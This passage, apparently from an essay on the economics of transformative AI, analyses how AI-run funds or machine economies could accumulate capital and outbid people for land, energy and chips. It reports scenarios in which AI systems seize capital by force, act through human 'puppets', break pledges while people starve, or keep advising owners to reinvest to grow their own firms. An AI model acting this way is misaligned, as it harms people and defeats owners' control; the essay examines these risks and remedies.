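In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey similarly conjectured that if some people discounted the future more than others, society would divide into thrifty people who lived in bliss and improvident people at subsistence level. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that cannot borrow against future wages. The most patient household keeps saving until the return on capital falls to its own discount rate. At that return, everyone else prefers to spend, so in the long run the most patient household owns all the capital.

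Becker's result is harsher than the example with the fund. If the return falls to 1%, someone who spends 4% of their wealth a year loses half of it about every 23 years. The impatient households in Becker's model can still live on their wages, but under premise 1 they could not. A very patient AI-run fund could therefore leave people with neither wages nor capital if it drove returns low enough.

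This conclusion does not always hold, even in theory. Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where new people keep arriving with no wealth in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*. In one of the model's two possible long-run outcomes, less patient people keep some of the capital. But the newcomers in the model can work and save, and saving would be difficult without wages.

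The winner could also be human, like the patient family in the earlier example. An AI system is a natural candidate because it has no children to support and no retirement to fund, but it would have to avoid losing its capital to bad investments, theft and taxes for a very long time.

Governments have dealt with similar owners before. The medieval Church received land and seldom gave it up, so the English crown passed the Statute of Mortmain in 1279 to restrict further gifts. Henry VIII later took the monasteries' land by force. A government could instead take the less drastic step of taxing the fund 4% of its wealth a year and paying the money to people, which would stop its share from growing. The rule that makes American foundations spend 5% a year would have the same effect, but it does not apply to ordinary companies.

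### Two economies side by side

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a dual economy in which AI systems pull ahead because their capital grows faster, not because people spend more. Managers might let AI systems control their own earnings, since firms that did so would gain market share, or AI systems might take control by force. The systems could then act as legal persons, sign agreements for their parent companies, operate through human "puppets" or break the law.

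People would keep working with their own capital, perhaps using simpler AI as a tool, while the AI economy became more self-contained. Incomes among people might even become more equal again, since their economy would still rely on human work, which is spread much more evenly than capital.

The human economy would then be like Restrepo's valley without AI, where people produce as they used to. Human labour would keep its value as long as people traded mostly with each other and had enough land and energy. Premise 5 could thus make premise 1 false for much of humanity. People would presumably also want to invest in the faster-growing economy, but AI-owned firms that could fund their expansion from profits would not need to sell them shares.

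*Redistributive Policies* also describes a worse case, in which AI systems disregard human property and seize all the capital. People would then have only the income the systems allowed them, possibly none.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, describes a scenario in which people willingly give up their position. Humanoid robots are patient listeners and good at keeping secrets, so many people come to think of them as friends. Some people argue that robots are a slave race, and many robots argue the same, partly because people have trained or asked them to. Courts and parliaments in more and more places grant robots rights, and some ban the ownership of highly intelligent robots.

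Robots then join the workforce as legal persons in their own trade unions. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. People soon become a minority of workers, consumers and voters. The only people who still matter economically are the few who own robots in places that allow it. The scenario ends with machines taking over farmland and most people starving.

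This scenario could begin without any robot disobeying an owner, because people give up ownership for moral reasons. But if the robots kept their pledge to give their earnings to charity, some of the money would presumably reach the hungry, so the scenario is possible only if they break the pledge or support charities that do not feed people. Lawmakers would also have to do the opposite of what Idaho, Utah and the other states with bans have done.

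### What could keep capital in human hands

Owners who don't understand their AI manager can still protect themselves by asking for money. A factory owner may be unable to judge a plan for a new mine, but she can easily tell whether a $1 million dividend has arrived. If the manager refuses to pay, she can replace it or go to court. An obedient manager would return the profits whenever she asked, so delegation alone does not make capital AI-held.

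She might never ask, though. A manager might advise her to reinvest $1 million at 12% for ten years, which would give her $3.1 million. That advice is reasonable, and it may be just as reasonable ten years later. A manager that served her interests would tell her when to start spending, while one that wanted a larger company could keep advising her to reinvest without lying. Alexander's long chains of companies could drift away from what humans want in much the same way, without anyone refusing an order.

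The routes therefore differ in how much disobedience they need.

| Route | Must AI disobey its owners? | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership by AI | No, if lawmakers grant it | Deny AI systems property |
| Trust or company with no human beneficiary | No, if its founding documents ask for growth | Require payments to living people |
| Owner who cannot check an AI manager | Yes, by refusing or misleading the owner | Demand dividends and use independent advisers |
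| Machines that favour copies of themselves | Only through a small hidden fault | Inspect, repair or replace the software |
| Seizure | Yes | Keep physical control of the machines |

A law that denies property to AI can prevent the first of these but would be weakest against seizure, since a system that could take a power station by force would not need legal ownership. Replacing a manager also fails if every available replacement has the same hidden fault, which is a good reason to keep AI systems from several independent developers.

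AI-held capital would not necessarily be bad for people. Developers try to build AI systems that care about human welfare, and if they succeed, a system that owned capital might spend some of it on people. Thirty years into the earlier example of a dual economy, a yearly gift of 1% of the AI-owned capital would be worth almost as much as everything people owned.

Generous AI owners would accumulate capital more slowly than selfish ones, but the selfish owners could take centuries to catch up. If generous systems started with 99% of AI-owned capital and gave away 1% of their holdings each year, selfish systems earning the same return would need about 460 years to match them. What AI owners want when they first acquire capital may therefore matter more to people than the slow selection for selfishness.

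## Competition between machines and people for land, energy and materials

Machines and people both need land and energy, whoever owns the machines. A further argument is that firms that run on machines will outbid people for these inputs. People could then have less than before, not just a smaller share of the total.

People can get more goods from a smaller share of output if output grows enough. If their share falls from 60% to 6% while output rises from 100 to 10,000, they get ten times as much. But a smaller share of land is less land, because the total is fixed. Suppose an island has 1,000 hectares, and every person and firm spends the same fraction of its money on land. People use 600 hectares when they have 60% of the money and 60 hectares when they have 6%, however much the island produces. Better farming might grow as much food on the 60 hectares as people used to grow on 600, but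 they would still have less space.

*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Joint Vienna Institute, 2024) separates inputs that firms can reproduce, such as computers and robots, from those they can't, such as land, energy and raw materials. Energy belongs in the second group only in the long run, because firms can keep building power stations for a long time before they run out of sunlight and fuel.

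In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes economic history as a series of bottlenecks. Before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce, so the lords who controlled it were powerful, and an extra worker produced little more than he ate. Machines then made human labour the scarce input, and living standards in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. If machines can do the labour as well, something else will become the bottleneck, though Korinek doesn't know what, and whoever owns it will do well.

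### The return of scarcity

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI explains why a single fixed input matters. If we copied the whole Earth, with every worker, machine and field, output would double and each worker would earn the same as before. If we copied only the workers and machines, they would have to share the original fields, so output would rise but not double, and each worker would add less to it.

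Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, uses a formula in which human and machine work simply add together:

Y = Tᵅ · (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

T is the fixed input, here land, and α is the share of output that goes to its owners. Suppose α is 0.2 and people always do 100 units of work. As machines multiply, the results are:

| Work by people and machines | Output | Total human wages | Income from land |
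|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 631 | 50 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 3,981 | 32 | 796 |
| 100,000 | 25,119 | 20 | 5,024 |

Wages fall by three-quarters while income from land rises about 250-fold, so a worker can rent about a thousandth as much land with an hour's pay as before. The rest of the output goes to the owners of the machines.

Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz call this the return of scarcity. As machines multiply, they drive up the price of inputs whose supply can't grow with them, real wages fall, and the owners of those inputs gain. In their account, as the Darden School of Business describes it, superintelligent machines or rich people enhanced by technology might command so much of the world's resources that most people fall below subsistence. The human population could shrink without anyone starving, since couples might decide that they couldn't afford a home with room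 for children.

The table holds technology fixed. Better technology would raise wages, but Barnett expects it to reach physical limits. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Korinek's slides also state that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population will fall towards zero in the long run unless people keep ownership of everything, machines have no use for the scarce inputs that human goods require, or machines depend on something that only people can make. Premise 1 more or less rules out the last of these conditions.

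### When energy prices rise faster than income

Korinek expects the goods that machines use to get cheaper faster than the goods that people use, because the latter take more human work to produce. Suppose chips and electricity get 20% cheaper each year, while rent, meals and childcare get 2% cheaper. After ten years, $100 buys about nine times as much chips and electricity as before, but only 1.2 times as much rent, meals and childcare. Korinek estimates that the machine side of the economy was already growing at double-digit rates in the 2010s, while the human side hardly grew.

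This reasoning depends on human work being expensive. If wages collapsed, childcare and restaurant meals would get cheaper too. JVI's slides suggest that labour-intensive goods may become relatively cheap and energy-intensive goods relatively expensive. Wages would then lose buying power mainly for goods that take a lot of land or energy to produce, such as food. In his lecture, Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices. If the price of food halved but wages fell by 90%, an hour's work would buy a fifth as much food as before.

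Energy can also become a problem for people whose incomes are growing. Suppose a household earns $100,000 a year and spends $5,000 of it, or 5%, on energy. Its income grows by 5% a year, energy prices rise by 10%, other prices stay the same, and the household doesn't change how much energy it uses. After t years, energy takes up this share of its income:

share = 5% × (1.10 / 1.05)ᵗ

The share doubles in about 15 years and reaches the whole budget in about 64.

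For most of that time the household would seem to prosper. The money it has left after paying for energy grows from $95,000 to about $560,000 in year 50, then falls to nothing over the next 14 years. It could keep energy's share of its budget at 5% by using about 4.5% less energy each year, but by year 64 it would be using only a twentieth as much as at the start. Energy would by then cost more than 400 times its original price, which would give investors a strong incentive to build power stations. The example is therefore realistic only if something stops them from building enough.

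### Owners of land and energy

If the household also owns shares in a power company that pay $5,000 in the first year, and these payments rise with the price of energy, the shares cover its energy bill for ever. If they pay $10,000 in the first year, the household has $5,000 left after the bill that year and about $587,000 in year 50, so rising energy prices make it richer. Shares that cover only half the bill postpone the crisis by about 15 years.

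Owning the scarce input can protect people even if AIs own the machines. When people own all the land in Korinek's model, machines end up earning only their upkeep, as Caplan predicted, and people collect all the income from land. This holds whether people also own the machines or the machines are "emancipated but broke".

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models how buyers would divide a scarce good. In one version, the share of land a buyer uses is the average of the share she owns and her share of the money, excluding income from land, that buyers have left after paying for machine-made goods. Suppose people have 1% of that money and machine-run firms have the rest. People would use 50.5% of the land and rent out the remainder if they owned all of it, but would use only 0.5% if they owned none.

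Song also shows that automation doesn't necessarily raise the price of land. When machine-made goods become cheaper, people may buy so many more of them that they have less left to spend on land. Suppose buyers have resources worth 10, and income from land equals whatever they don't spend on machine-made goods. If spending on these goods falls from 4 to 1, income from land rises from 6 to 9. If spending on them instead rises from 4 to 7, income from land falls from 6 to 3. However, the machines in this model use no land, so it leaves out competition between machines and people for land.

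### The family on an acre

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagines that he and his family have given up on the economy and live in luxury on an acre of land, perhaps in a commune of ten or a hundred people. The government, or the rest of the economy, starts to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land, energy and sunlight could run perhaps millions of digital minds.

Sunlight on an acre of land averages about 800 kilowatts. Present solar panels would turn roughly a fifth of that into electricity, enough to power about 8,000 human brains at 20 watts each. To fit a million minds on the acre, engineers would have to run each one on less than 1% of a brain's power or bring in electricity from elsewhere. With imported electricity, the minds would need little land and would compete with people mainly for energy.

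The economic claim is that the acre would earn far more in another use. That alone doesn't force the family off, because an owner can turn down $1 billion and keep her land. She can lose it if she chooses to sell, can't pay the tax, or has it taken by force by a government or neighbour. A tenant is in more danger, since the landlord will want the higher rent. Duvenaud points out that people already defend property taxes by arguing that they push older owners out of houses bigger than they need. A 1% tax on an acre worth $100,000 is $1,000 a year. If AI firms bid the acre's value up to $50 million, the tax rises to $500,000.

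The moral argument is that digital minds deserve the land more than people do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that some digital minds could resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, partly because there could be so many digital minds. Anyone who judges outcomes by total welfare, as Bentham did, might have to give them the land.

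But a million blissful minds with no money could not outbid the family. The moral claim would endanger the family only if somebody with power over them accepted it, such as a government that sets land taxes. Duvenaud thinks this could happen, and that society might condemn special protection for humans as "speciesist". He doesn't endorse the claim. He told Wiblin, the interviewer, that it would be very surprising if the best possible future required everyone now alive to die or suffer, and that people should be the ones to decide what happens.

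### Electricity near data centres

Households in parts of the United States already compete with data centres for electricity. Edwards (2026), in *Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers*, reports that PECO, which has about 1.7 million customers, is raising its household supply rate to 12.965 cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2026. The increase adds $8.91, or 5.4%, to the monthly bill of a household that uses 700 kilowatt-hours. Supply makes up about half of the bill, so the supply rate itself rises by about 11%.

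PECO blamed growing demand and the closure of power plants. PJM, which runs the wholesale market that PECO buys from, said prices were high mainly because data centres had added so much demand without a matching increase in supply. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in later years. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26, and then to $329 for 2026–27, the most the rules allowed. The price for 2027–28 also hit its limit, and PJM still bought less capacity than it wanted.

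But local causes must matter a great deal, because one state's electricity price increase was more than six times the national average (Duprey, 2026, *Electricity Prices Rose in 44 States*). Storm and wildfire damage, natural gas prices and the replacement of old power lines all affect bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity use grew faster tended to have smaller price increases.

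That result makes sense because much of the cost of a power grid is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year to sell a billion kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. A data centre then buys another 500 million, and the utility's costs rise to $120 million. The utility could cover those costs by charging everyone 8 cents. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that some utilities prevent such cuts by calculating rates from new costs but old sales figures. In this example, the utility would divide $120 million by the original billion kilowatt-hours and charge 12 cents.

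New demand can therefore lower bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't. PJM's territory is a fairly good example of demand from machines raising the price of something people need, but a rise of $9 a month is much less serious than losing access to electricity.

### Memory chips and Crucial

The memory chip market offers a clearer example of a supplier turning from consumers to AI companies. In December 2025 Micron, one of three firms that make most of the world's computer memory, announced that it would stop selling Crucial, its consumer memory brand since 1996. It planned to keep shipping Crucial products until February 2026. Micron said AI data centres had caused a surge in demand and it wanted to supply its larger customers in faster-growing markets.

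The chips that train and run AI use a special kind of memory. Micron says a gigabyte of it takes up about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so when a factory is full, each gigabyte made for AI displaces about three for laptops and phones. In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55 to 60% in one quarter.

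Micron's decision looks much like the factory owner's choice between joints and meals, but AI demand was not the only cause of the shortage. Memory makers had built too much capacity for the 2023 market, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in that financial year. The makers cut production and investment in response, so they had less capacity ready when demand returned. Micron also continued to sell memory to companies that make computers and phones for consumers, so it gave up only one of its routes to the public.

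The industry can build more factories, but this takes years. Micron didn't expect the first chips from its new plant in Idaho until 2027, so most of the extra supply was still to come at the end of 2026. Earlier shortages ended in gluts. Prices spiked in 2017 and 2018, for instance, then collapsed in 2019.

AI companies also compete with one another. In June 2026, Patel observed that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since appeared. As AI models improve, an hour of computing earns more, so customers will pay more for it. At least for now, this runs against Korinek's expectation that machines' goods get cheaper fastest.

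These bids for power and chips show how machines could price people out of a market. But funding for the bids, like the rest of the data-centre boom, still depends on human customers.

### New energy supply and resources in space

High energy prices encourage investors to build power plants, and the energy supply has plenty of room to grow. People use about 20 terawatts, while more than 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. Korinek notes in his lecture that firms can also work around many bottlenecks, for example by developing technology that needs less energy.

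Fast growth would soon use up this room. If energy use doubled every year, as output does in Binder's fastest calculation, it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 13 years. Heat would become a problem earlier. After six or seven doublings, fission or fusion plants supplying this energy would give off about 1% as much heat as arrives from the Sun, warming the planet roughly as much as the greenhouse gases people have added since 1750. A machine economy could avoid this only by growing more slowly, getting more output from each unit of energy, or moving off the planet.

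Wiblin thinks machine industry would move off Earth. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet to people and give up almost nothing. He asks why AI systems would care about capturing that last small share.

What the nearest firm would pay for a particular piece of land matters more than the total cost to machines. Suppose a company can put its equipment on an acre of farmland or in orbit, and orbit costs $50,000 a year more before rent. The company would pay up to $50,000 a year for the acre, whereas American cropland rents for about $160. Cheaper access to space would lower this limit on rents, but many people could lose their land before it fell to what farmers could afford.

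Duvenaud compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government that valued monkeys could set aside a protected forest. If the city instead grows one plot at a time, somebody eventually lives next to the last trees and gains a lot by clearing them, even if the forest matters little to the city as a whole.

The same problem weakens the reply that keeping people well would cost very little. If the machine economy used a thousand times as much energy as the world does now, people's current use would be only 0.1% of the total. But somebody would have to pay for that energy, and people without money couldn't. People's need for land would also be harder to meet than their need for energy, since farming takes up over a third of the Earth's land. Until machines spread into space or people find ways to grow food in much less room, feeding everyone would take up a large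 part of the land that machines might use.

### Land and income reserved for people

Korinek regards the scarcity of inputs that nobody can reproduce as what endangers humanity, and lists three policies governments could use against it: paying everyone a subsistence income, steering technology in directions that help people, or creating a "human reservation" by giving people restricted rights over land and other resources.

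An income protects people from rising prices only if it rises as fast as prices. A payment of $20,000 a year that covers food and rent now would cover only half of that cost if prices doubled. A right to a certain amount of land and energy each year avoids this problem, because a household gets the same amount whatever the price.

People would probably have to accept limits on selling these rights. A family that sold its acre for $50 million could live very well, but if it spent the money, its grandchildren would have neither land nor wages. Such sales would be especially tempting if AI-run firms could earn more from land than any human buyer, or could wait longer for a return.

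A reservation could serve as Restrepo's valley, where people produce as they did before AI. *parrotrobot's shortform*, a forum post, likewise says people could always leave and rebuild the economy of 2025 if they didn't have to compete with machines for land or energy. They would still need tools and factories.

The history of American Indian reservations shows that such protection may not last. In 1887 Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots, many of which their owners could later sell, and opening what it called surplus land to settlers. Native Americans held about 138 million acres that year and 48 million by 1934. A ban on sales by individual owners would have prevented only part of this loss, because more of it came from the government's disposal of "surplus" land.

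Duvenaud therefore wants to know who would make the promise to people and have the power to keep it. He thinks stable protection probably requires strong global coordination, but that also frightens him because a bad world government might be impossible to remove. People now have a lot of influence but coordinate poorly, and he expects their coordination to improve just as their influence declines. He can't say whether they will secure an agreement before they are too weak to insist on one.
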